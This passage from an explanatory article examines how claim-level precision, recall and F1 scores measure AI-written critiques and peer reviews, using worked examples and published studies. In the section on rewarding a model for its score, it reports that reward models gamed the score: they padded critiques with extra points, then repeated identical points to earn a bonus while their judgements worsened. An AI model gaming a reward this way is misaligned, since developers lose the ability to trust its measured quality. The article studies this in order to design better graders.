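| Sample, unmatched | 1/4 |

The average is 0.375. Eli has only one set of two, so his score stays at 0.50 and he overtakes Dana.

A review with 36 criticisms has far too many sets to list, but the average can be calculated directly. If *m* of a reviewer's *N* criticisms match a given reference point, the share of sets that cover the point is

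1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of sets that contain none of the *m* matching criticisms. For each point that Dana covers, this gives 1 − C(3, 2)/C(4, 2) = 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Three such points out of four in the reference give 1.5/4, or 0.375 again.

Under this formula, a reviewer can also raise her score by repeating a point. If Dana replaced her unmatched criticism with a second remark about error bars, two of her four criticisms would match that point, and its share would rise from 0.5 to 0.83. Her corrected score would be 0.46, although she would have told the authors nothing new. Fichtl and colleagues limit this problem by telling GPT-5.5 to merge remarks that make the same point when it splits a review.

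Before the correction, GPT-5 covered more of the weaknesses human reviewers had raised than another human reviewer did. Afterwards it was about level with the humans, and all the reviewers' scores were close together, so most of GPT-5's advantage came from making more criticisms.

Whether that advantage should count depends on the reader. An author who wants to fix everything before submission would rather have Dana's review, while an editor with twenty reports to read might prefer Eli's. The correction selects criticisms at random, so it may also be unfair to a reviewer who could have chosen well. If asked for two criticisms, Dana would probably have dropped the weakest ones. Setting a limit in advance tests how well a reviewer chooses. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms. They averaged 4.2 per paper and still covered as much of a human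 review as another human did with about twice as many.

### Experts share few points

The main objection to recall is that a good critic can score badly by noticing different things from the person who wrote the reference. Experts in the study by Kim and colleagues repeated only about a quarter of each other's criticisms, and Gusev cites a 1990 study by Fiske and Fogg in which two reviewers usually shared no critical point. If the reference is one expert's review, a recall of about 0.25 is normal for another expert and is weak evidence that the critic did a bad job.

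Part of this disagreement is useful. Editors often choose reviewers with different expertise, so that a statistician checks the analysis and a biologist checks the experiment. The statistician may miss a real problem with the cell cultures, but nobody expected them to find it. Other disagreements are matters of taste, and a critic who leaves out such a point may not have missed anything.

Pooling several experts' reviews makes the score depend less on which expert wrote the reference. But full recall is not a reasonable target for one critic, because the pooled list combines points that different specialists noticed.

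A human baseline helps more with this problem. Fichtl and colleagues take out one human review, score it against the other human reviews of the same paper, and repeat this for each reviewer. The average, called a leave-one-out baseline, shows what an ordinary expert would score:

| Reviewer | ICLR | *Nature Communications* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Human, leave-one-out | 0.27 | 0.14 |

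GPT-5 scored much lower on the journal papers than on the conference papers, but the human score in the second row also fell by about half. The drop may therefore mostly reflect greater variety among the journal's reviewers, rather than worse reviews by GPT-5. These are raw scores, and much of GPT-5's lead over the humans in both columns comes from the length of its reviews.

The baseline also has limits, because it measures how much experts agree, which is not the same as quality. If every human reviewer missed a fatal error, a critic who also missed it would not be penalized.

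It also matters which points a critic misses. GPT-5.5 sorted the human criticisms by how serious they seemed, judging only from the reviews. GPT-5 covered 46% of those that had to be addressed for the paper's conclusions to hold, 34% of those that would substantially improve the paper, and 12% of the minor ones. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern using expert ratings. One AI reviewer covered about 27% of all human criticisms but 36.3% of those that experts rated correct, significant and well supported. Some of the apparent low recall therefore comes from not repeating weak or trivial complaints.

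These corrections are not enough for creative work. One editor might want a faster opening to a short story and another a different narrator, and the writer could reasonably ignore both. Adding more editors would lengthen the list of points without bringing it closer to the set that every good critic should raise.

### Real problems that no reference lists

Recall does not change when a critic finds a real problem that is missing from the reference. This is common. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. Experts rated 48.1% of these unmatched criticisms correct, significant and well supported, not far below the 54.8% for the matched ones.

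An incomplete reference does not always distort recall. Suppose a paper has 20 real problems, of which the reference lists 8, and three critics find 10 problems each. Their true recall is the same, but their measured recall depends on which problems they find:

| Critic | Real problems found | Found and listed | Measured recall | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 10 of 20 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
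| Gus | 10 of 20 | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Hana | 10 of 20 | 1 of 8 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

Fay is as likely to find a listed problem as an unlisted one, so the missing entries don't lower her score. Gus notices the same kinds of problem as the people who wrote the reference. Hana notices what they overlook, so she gets the lowest score even though she would be the most useful addition to the panel.

This matters when a model writes the reference, because AI reviewers tend to make the same points as one another. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper. About 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3% of the pairs from two humans and 5% of the pairs from one human and one AI. If this also holds for MetaCritique's reference critiques, AI critics are more often in Gus's position and human critics in Hana's.

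A grader can reduce the problem by checking unmatched claims and adding the true and important ones to the list. Naik and colleagues did something similar when they corrected the pseudo-references before rating the reviews, although their additions came from the people checking the list. If the additions come from the critics being scored, the grader has to check every critic's unmatched claims. Suppose Fay and a rival each cover 4 of the 8 listed problems, and the grader checks only Fay's other claims and adds 3 of them. Fay's recall rises to 7/11, or 0.64. If the rival raised none of those 3, the rival's recall falls to 4/11, or 0.36, even if the rival's unchecked claims include equally good discoveries.

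## Combining the claims into one score

MetaCritique counts every claim equally when turning the labels into a score, so harmless remarks can make up for a serious mistake. Suppose two more critics look at the chatbot's answer about the Moon. Ivo writes that the answer is correct, that the Moon orbits the Earth, that the Sun lights half of the Moon, and that a full moon rises around sunset. Jun writes that the answer is wrong, that the Earth's shadow does not cause the phases, that the cycle does not take 35 days, and that Galileo was the first person to explain the phases.

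Each critique contains four claims, one of them false, so both have a precision of 0.75. (Greek astronomers explained the phases about two thousand years before Galileo.) But Ivo's readers would still believe both of the chatbot's mistakes, while Jun's readers would be wrong only about the history of astronomy. Vicuna-33B's critique of the Kevin and Nick answer similarly scored 5/7 despite its wrong verdict, because most of its other claims were true but harmless.

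### Weighting by importance

One remedy is to give important claims more weight. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner and colleagues go further with VITAL, a set of scores that count only the most important claims. They designed it for chatbot answers, but the arithmetic works for critiques too. A language model labels each claim vital, okay or less important for answering the user's question, without considering whether the claim is true. VITAL precision is the share of vital claims that trusted sources support, and VITAL recall is the share of vital reference points that the answer contains. A stricter version flags the whole answer if any vital claim is false or any vital point is missing.

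To test these scores, the team had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then make two damaged copies of each answer, one without the most important piece of information and one with a false version of it. For example, in an answer about Geronimo's tribe, GPT-4o changed the first "Apache" to "Sioux" and changed nothing else. The table shows the results, in percent, for questions with a single right answer.

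| Score | Normal answer | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, all claims | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Precision, vital claims | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Recall, all points | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Recall, vital points | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Answers with a false vital claim | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |

Falsifying the key fact lowers ordinary precision by 6 points and VITAL precision by 24. Neither kind of precision detects a missing fact, which requires measuring recall. The flag marks nine in ten falsified answers but also 45% of normal ones, so a single flag is weak evidence that an answer was falsified. The test also favours VITAL somewhat, because GPT-4o selected the fact to falsify and later labelled which claims were vital.

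VITAL's advantage is much smaller for open-ended requests, such as "tell me about George Washington", where falsifying a key fact lowers ordinary precision by about 5 points and VITAL precision by about 7. GPT-4o labels about 11 of the 29 claims in such an answer vital, compared with 4 of 22 for single-answer questions, so one falsehood changes the score less. A critique of a fill-in-the-blank answer is like an answer to a single-answer question, since one claim decides whether it is useful. A review of a scientific paper is more like an open-ended answer, so VITAL would probably help less.

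A milder approach keeps every point but counts some more than others. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Like Human Examiners*, split a reference answer into points and give each a weight of 3 (critical), 2 (moderate) or 1 (minor), as an examiner might. An answer earns full, half or no credit for each point, and its score is

score = sum of (credit × weight) / sum of weights

A separate penalty adds up the weights of the points that the answer contradicts and divides by the same total.

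Both ideas separate Ivo from Jun. Suppose the grader considers the verdict and the two faults in the chatbot's answer critical, and everything else minor. Applied to precision, the rules give:

| Rule | Ivo | Jun |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Weights of 3, 2 and 1 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| Vital claims only | 0/1 = 0 | 3/3 = 1 |

In most cases, though, weights may change very little. Yu and colleagues compared their scores with a quality ranking of the same answers on three datasets. The correlations were 0.545, 0.582 and 0.338 with importance weights, 0.540, 0.592 and 0.333 with equal weights, and 0.526, 0.546 and 0.328 with random weights. The team concludes that modelling importance is necessary, but its figures hardly support this. Importance weights beat equal weights by only 0.005 on two datasets and did worse on the other.

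These results are compatible with the VITAL experiment. An answer that covers the critical points usually covers many of the minor ones too, so most answers rank in roughly the same order whether claims are weighted or counted equally. Weights matter most when answers differ only in the key fact, as in the pairs Wanner's team built. They matter in the same way for a critique that gets the verdict wrong but makes several true minor points.

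### Selecting claims

A grader can also drop claims before counting. According to Wanner and colleagues, Core, a method by Jiang and colleagues (2025), deals with the redundancy that splitting a text creates by selecting claims that are unique and informative. If Jun had made the point about the Earth's shadow three times in different words, a filter like this would keep one version. It might also drop "the Moon orbits the Earth" from Ivo's critique, because almost any text about the Moon could contain it.

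Selection reduces how much padding can raise precision, but it doesn't ensure that a wrong verdict lowers the score enough. If the filter dropped all three of Ivo's asides, his precision would be 0, as it should be. If it kept two of them as informative, his precision would be 2/3, because the false verdict would again count for no more than either aside.

### Do weights bring back the overall judgement?

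To call a claim critical, a grader needs a view of what matters in the work as a whole. Splitting was supposed to make that view unnecessary, or at least limit its influence. If one grader thinks the cause of the phases is the most important part of the Moon question and another thinks the length of the cycle is, they will weight the same claims differently. Their scores will then differ for the same reason their overall marks would have differed without splitting.

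Expert ratings of philosophical critiques show why people want to weight claims and why the weights are hard to assign. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) rated 951 critiques on several scales from 0 to 1. Correctness measures how far a critique makes true rather than false claims. Centrality measures how important the attacked issue is to the original text, and strength measures how well the attack succeeds.

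One text claims to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. A critic replies that the argument is valid but fails to derive an "ought" from an "is", because the first premise already contains an "ought". This reason is wrong, because the first premise only reports what somebody believes. The other two claims are right, since the three raters gave full marks for correctness to a better critique that makes both of them but finds the hidden "ought" in the second premise. Counting claims equally would give the first critique 2/3, but the same raters gave it 0.20, 0 and 0 for correctness. This suggests that they judged the mistake by how much of the critique depended on it.

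A critique can also be entirely true but matter little. Four raters scored a critique of approval voting between 0.96 and 1 for correctness, but only 0.33 to 0.50 for centrality, because it attacked one of several arguments for the system. Their overall ratings were between 0.27 and 0.35.

But the experts found centrality hard to judge. They disagreed about it when they disagreed about a text's main conclusion, and they often couldn't tell whether a critique was a strong attack on a side issue or a weak attack on the main issue. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product of strength and centrality when they compare models' ratings with human ones.

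When Yu and colleagues mixed an overall score into the weighted score, the correlation with the quality ranking rose on seven of ten datasets. This is weak evidence that an overall judgement captures something weighted points miss, because GPT-4o produced the ranking by judging whole answers. A score that includes an overall judgement would naturally agree better with that ranking.

The best reply to the objection is that equal weights aren't neutral either. If each claim counts once, a point's weight is the number of claims the grader happens to split it into. The reference critique for the Moon answer has two claims about the cause and two about the length. If the grader had split the cause into three claims, the recall of a critic who dealt fully with the length and ignored the cause would drop from 2/4 to 2/5. Explicit weights make each point's weight a deliberate choice that readers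 can inspect and dispute.

Graders can also limit how much an overall impression affects the weights. For recall, they can fix the weights on the reference list before reading any critique, so that the same weights apply to every critique. This is impossible for precision, because the claims come from the critique itself, but graders can label each claim's importance before checking whether it is true. They could also weight each point by the number of experts who make it, as in the Pyramid method, but experts repeat so few of one another's criticisms that most points would be counted only once.

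Wanner and colleagues leave open how to choose the numerical weights. They tried weights that fall steadily from the most important claim to the least, but do not recommend them, because claims seldom form such a strict order. Until someone settles this, it seems sensible to report both the weighted and equally weighted scores. If the scores rank two critics differently, a reader can find the few claims responsible.

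### Averaging over several critiques

Most studies score a critic on many critiques, and there are two common ways to combine the results. A *macro* average scores each critique separately and takes the mean. A *micro* average pools all the claims and computes one score. Suppose a critic has written a short critique and a long one:

| | True claims | Precision | Reference claims covered | Recall | F1 |
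|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short critique | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Long critique | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Macro average | – | 0.75 | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Micro average | 7 of 12 | 0.58 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Micro precision is the fraction of true claims among all claims pooled across critiques, so longer critiques count for more. Macro precision averages the precision of each critique, so every critique counts equally. The choice between them can reverse a ranking. If another critic makes 6 claims in each of the two critiques and 4 are true each time, its precision is 0.67 by either method, which is higher than this critic's micro precision but lower than its macro precision.

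Macro F1 is also ambiguous. The value of 0.50 in the table is the mean of 0.40 and 0.60, but some people calculate F1 from macro precision and macro recall, which gives 2 × 0.75 × 0.50 / 1.25 = 0.60. A paper that reports "average F1" needs to give the formula, because the value could be 0.50, 0.54 or 0.60 for the same two critiques. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting both pooled and per-critique scores.

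The macro average is usually more informative for a reader who will see one critique at a time. However, very short critiques make it noisy, since a critique with a single claim has a precision of either 0 or 1. A critique with no claims has a precision of 0/0, so the grader has to exclude it or choose a value. Pooling avoids that decision, but only because the empty critique then has no effect on precision.

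The average also depends on which critiques it includes. Li and colleagues compare seven versions of a model that picks the better of two answers and explains the choice. They average F1 per critique, but only over questions on which all seven versions picked the right answer. This keeps wrong verdicts from affecting the comparison of explanations. It probably also leaves mostly easy questions, so the average may be a poor measure of critiques of hard cases.

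### Rewarding a model for its score

A grader that makes small errors can still measure critiques usefully. But if developers reward a model for a high score, training will favor whatever raises the score most easily, exposing weaknesses in the formula.

Wang and colleagues ran into this when they trained reward models, which compare two answers so that developers can train a chatbot on the preferred ones. Developers usually reward such a model only for picking the answer that people preferred. With two options, it can often be right for bad reasons. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right answer, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, and for one 7-billion-parameter model the figure was 44%. The team's method, RM-NLHF, therefore adds a bonus for critiques that resemble a human's:

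- an invalid format earns −1;
- a wrong pick earns 0, whatever the critique contains;
- a right pick earns 1, plus a bonus of up to 1 if the critique's F1 against the human critique is above 0.5.

The second rule makes the verdict a condition instead of one of the claims, so true but minor claims can't compensate for a wrong pick. The third rule also accounts for importance, because the grading model counts only arguments strong enough to decide the choice. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, that error is the only reference point. Taken literally, this can be harsh. A model that finds the fatal error and gives two more strong arguments has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/3. Its F1 is exactly 0.5, so it gets no bonus.

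At first the team rewarded recall alone. The models learned to write too many points, and their reward rose while their benchmark results got worse.

F1 penalises unmatched points, and it worked for longer. Late in extended training, however, the critiques became very long, the bonus rose unreasonably and the picks got worse. The models had learned to repeat identical points. Repetition should not raise F1 under a strict count, because each reference point can match only once, but a careless grader might accept every copy as a match. Suppose the human critique has two arguments, and the model makes one of them plus two points that match nothing. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.40. If the model adds three copies of its good point and the grader accepts them all, precision rises to 4/6 and F1 to 0.57, which is enough for the bonus.

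The team fixed this by having the grading model check for repetition first and give repetitive critiques a score of zero. This removes the incentive to repeat, but it could also penalize a critique for ending with a summary. The rule that a wrong pick scores zero also helped. Without it, critique quality stopped improving later in training and sometimes fell.

Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs had human critiques, so Wang's team trained another model to predict the bonus for the rest, and kept updating it as the critiques changed. In a smaller experiment, the team tried the simpler option of leaving such pairs without a bonus, treating a random half of one dataset as if it had no human critiques. Giving the bonus only to the other half led to worse results than never giving it, which the team attributes to conflicting rewards.

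The measured gains are smaller than the paper suggests. The paper lists an average accuracy of 64.81% on seven benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter model, but the seven scores in the same row average 63.44%. The same model trained without the bonus averaged 61.58%, so the bonus added about 1.9 points, not the 3.2 implied by the listed average. Withholding the bonus for wrong picks added about 0.6 points, not 2.

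The effect on later uses was larger. Wang and colleagues trained one chatbot with the new reward model and another with a version that had learned only from right and wrong picks. Four AI judges preferred the first chatbot's answers 52% of the time and the second's 39%; the rest were ties. When another model used each reward model's critiques to revise computer programs, 87.2% passed their tests with the new reward model's critiques and 82.3% with the other's.

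### Keypoint-F1

EnGRICH, the training method of Li and colleagues, replaces the comparison of two critiques with a checklist. One model reads the question and both answers and writes one to five keypoints that a good critique should cover. Another model, the verifier, compares the critique with each keypoint and gives it one of three labels:

- *matched* (*m*), if the critique states the whole point correctly;
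- *missing* (*u*), if the critique leaves the point out or covers only part of it;
- *misstated* (*e*), if the critique contradicts it.

For example, the keypoint might be that Answer B's multiplication is wrong. The remark that B is less detailed misses this keypoint, and the remark that B calculates correctly misstates it.

A misstated keypoint counts against the critic twice, since the critic has made a false claim and has also failed to make the true one. Precision and recall are therefore

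P = *m*/(*m* + *e*)

R = *m*/(*m* + *u* + *e*)

To combine them, put the product and the sum over the same denominator:

PR = *m*² / [(*m* + *e*)(*m* + *u* + *e*)]

P + R = *m*(2*m* + *u* + 2*e*) / [(*m* + *e*)(*m* + *u* + *e*)]

The denominators cancel in F1 = 2PR/(P + R), leaving

F1 = 2*m*/(2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

A critique that matches three keypoints, misses one and misstates one has a precision of 3/4, a recall of 3/5 and an F1 of 6/9, or 0.67. The next table shows how a single change to that critique would affect the score.

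| Change | *m*, *u*, *e* | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1, 1 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| Remove the misstated point | 3, 2, 0 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Add the missing point | 4, 0, 1 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Correct the misstated point | 4, 1, 0 | 8/9 = 0.89 |

The formula scores an omission higher than a mistake, but it still rewards some guessing. Suppose the critic is unsure about the misstated point. Leaving it out gives a score of 0.75, a right guess gives 0.89 and a wrong guess gives 0.67. Guessing therefore raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above 37.5%. A critic that has matched nothing loses nothing by guessing, because its score is 0 whether it misstates a point or omits it.

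The larger gap is that false claims outside the checklist don't lower the score, because the verifier is instructed to judge only the supplied points. Suppose the critique in the example makes one claim about each of the four keypoints it addresses, three right and one wrong, and then adds six false claims outside the checklist. *m*, *u* and *e* stay the same, so F1 is still 0.67. If precision covered all ten claims, it would be 3/10, and with the same recall F1 would be 0.40. Keypoint-F1 "precision" is the share of the addressed keypoints that the critic got right, so a high value does not mean that most of the critique is true.

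Each keypoint gets one label however often the critic mentions it, so a model can't raise this score by repeating itself, the problem that Wang and colleagues found. A model could still try to cover more keypoints by writing about everything it can. This does not seem to have happened, since EnGRICH's critiques were about as long as those from the other training methods. But it might happen with longer training. Li's team made only one pass through its 60,000 training pairs, and Wang's models began repeating themselves only late in a longer run.

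### Results with Keypoint-F1

Li and colleagues also make the score depend on the verdict. A critique that picks the wrong answer scores 0, and one that picks the right answer scores 1 plus half its Keypoint-F1. If all eight of the model's attempts at a question pick the right answer, rewarding only the pick would give them equal scores, and the model would learn nothing from them. Adding Keypoint-F1 gives the better critiques higher scores. If all eight are wrong, the model revises one attempt using the keypoints and their labels, without being told which answer people preferred.

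Only 12,000 of the training pairs came with human critiques, and the model that writes the checklists trained on those first. It then trained on all the pairs and received a higher reward when its checklists ranked critiques with the right pick above critiques with the wrong one.

The table gives the average score, in percent, on seven benchmarks for two starting models. Each of the last four rows shows the results with one part of the method removed.

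| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Reward for right picks only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| RM-NLHF, rerun by Li's team | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |
| No Keypoint-F1 in the reward | 66.94 | 68.15 |
| No guided revisions | 68.26 | 69.29 |
| Checklist writer stops learning early | 66.24 | 66.68 |
| Keypoints used only on pairs with human critiques | 67.19 | 67.36 |

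EnGRICH beats the reward for right picks by about 3 points on both models. In this rerun, RM-NLHF does about as well as that simpler reward, which suggests that the benefit of rewarding similarity to human critiques depends on the setup. This doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' result, because the rerun used smaller training sets and different starting models.

Removing Keypoint-F1 from the reward lowers performance by about 2 points. Performance drops more when the checklist writer's training stops after the initial stage on human critiques. On Gemma3-12B, that version does worse than the simple reward for correct picks, even though it still uses Keypoint-F1. A claim-level reward can therefore hurt performance if the list of expected claims is poor, and improving the list can matter more than adding the score.

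Li's team also scored the critiques with a different F1, which compares every claim in a critique with a human checklist and so penalises extra claims. Including Keypoint-F1 in the reward raised this score from 14.5% to 18.2% for Qwen3-4B and from 15.0% to 19.4% for Gemma3-12B, so the models were not simply adding false claims that Keypoint-F1 does not penalise. These scores are low, but human experts also overlap little with one another.

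Finally, the team used the Gemma3-12B reward models to train a chatbot, which tests them on something other than agreement with a checklist. Before this training, the chatbot scored 84.8% on a benchmark of following precise instructions. Training with EnGRICH raised the score to 87.1%, while training with the reward model that had learned only from right and wrong picks lowered it to 83.7%.

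## How extraction errors change the scores

The scoring formulas take the list of claims as given, but a model usually writes that list, and the model's mistakes change a critic's score even though the critique stays the same. For example, Jun's critique of the Moon answer makes three true claims (the answer is wrong, the Earth's shadow does not cause the phases, and the cycle does not take 35 days) and one false claim (Galileo was the first person to explain the phases), so its precision should be 0.75.

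### Six errors in one critique

| Error | What the extractor does | True claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lists the four claims | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Omitted | Leaves out Galileo | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Omitted | Leaves out the 35 days | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Invented | Adds "The cycle takes 25 days", which Jun never wrote | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |
| Over-split | Turns the claim about the shadow into four true claims | 6 of 7 | 0.86 |
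| Over-split | Turns the claim about Galileo into three false claims | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| Under-split | Joins the shadow and Galileo in one claim | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Duplicated | Lists the claim about the shadow twice | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| Duplicated | Lists the claim about Galileo twice | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |
| Context-stripped | Shortens the third claim to "It does not take 35 days" | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |

The four true claims could be that the Earth has a shadow, that the Moon has phases, that the phases have a cause, and that the shadow is not the cause. The extractor might turn the false claim about Galileo into three by adding that nobody had explained the phases before him and that the ancient Greeks could not explain them. In the last row, the grading model marks a true claim false because the claim doesn't make clear what "it" refers to.

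The perfect score comes from omitting the claim about Galileo. An extractor could plausibly do this, because the claim is an aside and extraction prompts often ask only for claims worth checking.

Over-splitting is harmless if it is even. Suppose the extractor turns each true claim into *a* pieces on average and each false claim into *b* pieces, and every piece is as true or false as the original. If a share *p* of the original claims are true, then

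measured precision = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

When *a* and *b* are equal, this equals *p*. Doubling all of Jun's claims gives 6/8, which is still 0.75. But a critic who explains true points at length and states false ones briefly will score higher. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, Jun's precision rises to 0.86.

The pieces of a false claim can also be true. "Galileo was the first person to explain the phases" contains the true statements that Galileo was a person and that the phases have an explanation. If the extractor splits each of Jun's four claims into three pieces, and only one of the twelve is false, precision is 11/12, or 0.92. This kind of splitting raises the precision of every critic who makes mistakes.

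Uneven splitting is common. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a fact-checking study, ChatGPT and human annotators split the same 277 sentences into claims. Their claim counts differed for 66 sentences, with ChatGPT producing more claims for 48 and fewer for 18.

### Adding verification errors

Even with a perfect list, the grading model will mislabel some claims. Suppose it accepts true claims with probability *s* and false ones with probability *f*. Then

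expected precision = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

The earlier formula for a faulty reference answer is the special case where *s* = 1 − *e* and *f* = *e*. With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, a critic with a true precision of 0.8 scores 0.76 on average, and one with a true precision of 0.5 scores 0.55. At these values, extraction errors shift average scores from the true precision toward 2/3, so critics look more alike than they are.

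The critic with the higher real precision still scores higher as long as *s* is larger than *f*, but the gap between the two critics shrinks from 0.30 to 0.21, which is (*s* − *f*) times the real gap. The grader can correct for this on average by computing *p* = (measured precision − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

This only works if *s* and *f* are the same for both critics. Suppose one critic writes claims that depend heavily on context, so the grading model accepts only 70% of the true ones. With a true precision of 0.80, this critic scores 0.60. A second critic has a true precision of 0.70, but its claims are easier to check, so it scores 0.69 and ranks above the more precise critic.

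The score for a single critique is also noisy. If the grading model's errors are independent, Jun's expected score is 0.725, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. Averaging over 100 similar critiques reduces the standard deviation to about 0.016 but does not reduce the bias.

### Errors in the reference and errors in the critique

The reference for the Moon answer has four claims. Jun covers two, and Ben, who also explains the lit half of the Moon, covers three. An extraction error in this list affects both of them:

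| Error in the reference list | Jun's recall | Ben's recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Adds a claim that neither critic covers | 2/5 = 0.40 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Splits the claim about the lit half into three | 2/6 = 0.33 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Omits the claim about the lit half | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

The added claim multiplies both critics' scores by 4/5, so it can't change their order. Of the other two errors, one doubles the gap between the scores and the other erases it. But in all three cases both critics are scored against the same faulty list, so a person who finds the error can correct it once for everyone.

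Errors in the scored critique's own list are harder to control, because the extractor makes new ones for each critic, and these depend on how the critic writes. Short sentences with one point each are easy to split, but the extractor is more likely to omit claims or lose context when sentences are long and full of pronouns and asides. A difference in score between two critics can therefore be partly due to style.

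In MetaCritique, errors in extracting claims from a critique affect precision but not recall, because the grading model looks for each reference claim in the critique's full text. In methods that match one list of claims against another, omitting a claim from the critique's list can also lower recall.

When one model does every step, its errors at different steps are likely to have the same cause. Suppose the model puts a 27.3-day cycle in both the reference answer and the reference critique. A critic who correctly writes 29.5 days then loses precision because that claim is marked false, and recall because the 27.3 is missing. Similarly, if the model misreads the critic's sentence during extraction, it might well misread it the same way when checking its own list of claims. Scoring more critiques won't average out such errors.

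### How much the extractor moves a score

Wanner and colleagues measured this in fact-checking. They computed FActScore, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, for the same biographies by 12 models as before, changing the extractor but not the verifier. The last column shows the score after a filter removed claims that the original sentence did not support.

| Extractor | Claims per biography | FActScore | After the filter |
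|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical parser, then a language model | 33.2 | 24.1% | 27.6% |
| Prompt from WiCE, a fact-checking project | 20.2 | 33.0% | 37.2% |
| Wanner's own prompt | 43.5 | 33.0% | 35.6% |
| Prompt that includes a parse of the sentence | 28.1 | 33.8% | 37.0% |
| Prompt from Chen and colleagues | 32.9 | 34.9% | 37.9% |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% | 38.0% |

The original sentences supported only 86% of the parser-based extractor's claims, compared with 94% to 98% for the five other extractors. For example, it produced "Rights are civil" from a mention of "civil rights", and "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about John Nash's degrees. GPT-4's biographies also ranked third with this extractor, behind those of ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B, but first with the other five.

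Without the parser-based extractor, the scores span only 2.3 points. The number of claims doesn't predict the score, since the coarsest and finest prompts both give 33.0%. Opposite errors may be cancelling out, with large claims failing because of one false detail and small ones because they have lost their context. The wording of the instruction also seems to matter little, since Chen's prompt and FActScore's have different instructions but the same worked examples, and their results are almost identical.

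The filter raised every score, by 2.6 to 4.2 points, but it did not bring the five prompts' scores closer together. Invented claims can't explain all of the rise, because with the WiCE prompt the filter removed only 0.2 claims per biography and the score still rose by 4.2 points. The data includes refusals, in which a model apologises for having no information about the person. The filter may have removed every claim from some of these, which would take their very low scores out of the average.

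If so, the filter mostly raises the scores of models that refuse often, and it can change how models rank. With Wanner's prompt, Vicuna 13B's score rose from 31.1% to 37.7%, overtaking Alpaca 7B's, which went from 35.0% to 34.9%. Extraction errors can also depend heavily on which model wrote the text. The original text supported 98.7% of the claims extracted from Alpaca 7B's biographies, but only 88.9% of those from Vicuna 13B's.

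### Lost context

In *DNDSCORE*, a follow-up also on fact-checking, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) varied how much context the verifier receives with each claim. They used the same biographies and fine-grained splitting method.

| What the verifier checks | Share supported |
|---|---|
| Small claim alone | 33.0% |
| Small claim, with the original sentence as context | 41.5% |
| Small claim rewritten to include context | 46.0% |
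| Small claim, with its rewritten version as context | 46.4% |
| Claims from a rewritten sentence, with that sentence as context | 61.5% |

The first row is low partly because the verifier has to judge claims such as "She has appeared in several television series" without knowing who "she" is. In a variant where one prompt produced each claim with and without added context, the context changed about 19% of the labels, mostly from false to true. Almost half of the false-to-true changes involved replacing a pronoun.

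Rewriting can also add mistakes. One true claim was that Fuerza Guerrera, a Mexican wrestler, began his wrestling career. The rewrite gave him another wrestler's real name, and the verifier rejected it. The verifier accepted the original claim when it received the original and the rewrite separately, with instructions to judge only the original. The team recommends this method, and the reasoning is sound, but they did not compare the scores with human labels, so the 61.5% in the last row may not be closer to the truth than the 46.4% above it.

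Another repair is to recheck the evidence against the whole claim after checking its parts. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had three language models check claims by splitting them into who, what, when, where, why and how. On FEVER, a standard fact-checking dataset, splitting reduced the accuracy of Gemma2-9B from 88.7% to 61.1%, because evidence that supports each part does not always support the whole claim. When the model rechecked the evidence against the full claim, accuracy rose to 78.7%. Splitting lowered accuracy in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, and rechecking recovered 53.2% of the lost accuracy.

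These losses would probably be smaller for MetaCritique, because its prompts supply much of the missing context. They matter more for long reviews, where a phrase like "this assumption" could refer to any of several assumptions.

### The right size depends on the verifier

*Decomposition Dilemmas*, a 2024 fact-checking study by Hu, Long and Wang, found a trade-off between the accuracy gained by splitting claims and the noise that splitting adds, according to Wanner and colleagues' summary in *DNDSCORE*. Splitting helps a verifier that struggles with long claims more than one that can already handle them, because the latter gains little and still has to deal with the noise.

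*MiniCheck* (2024) only partly fits this pattern. Splitting each claim into two to four facts barely changed GPT-4's fact-checking results, but it sometimes improved and sometimes worsened those of smaller specialised checkers.

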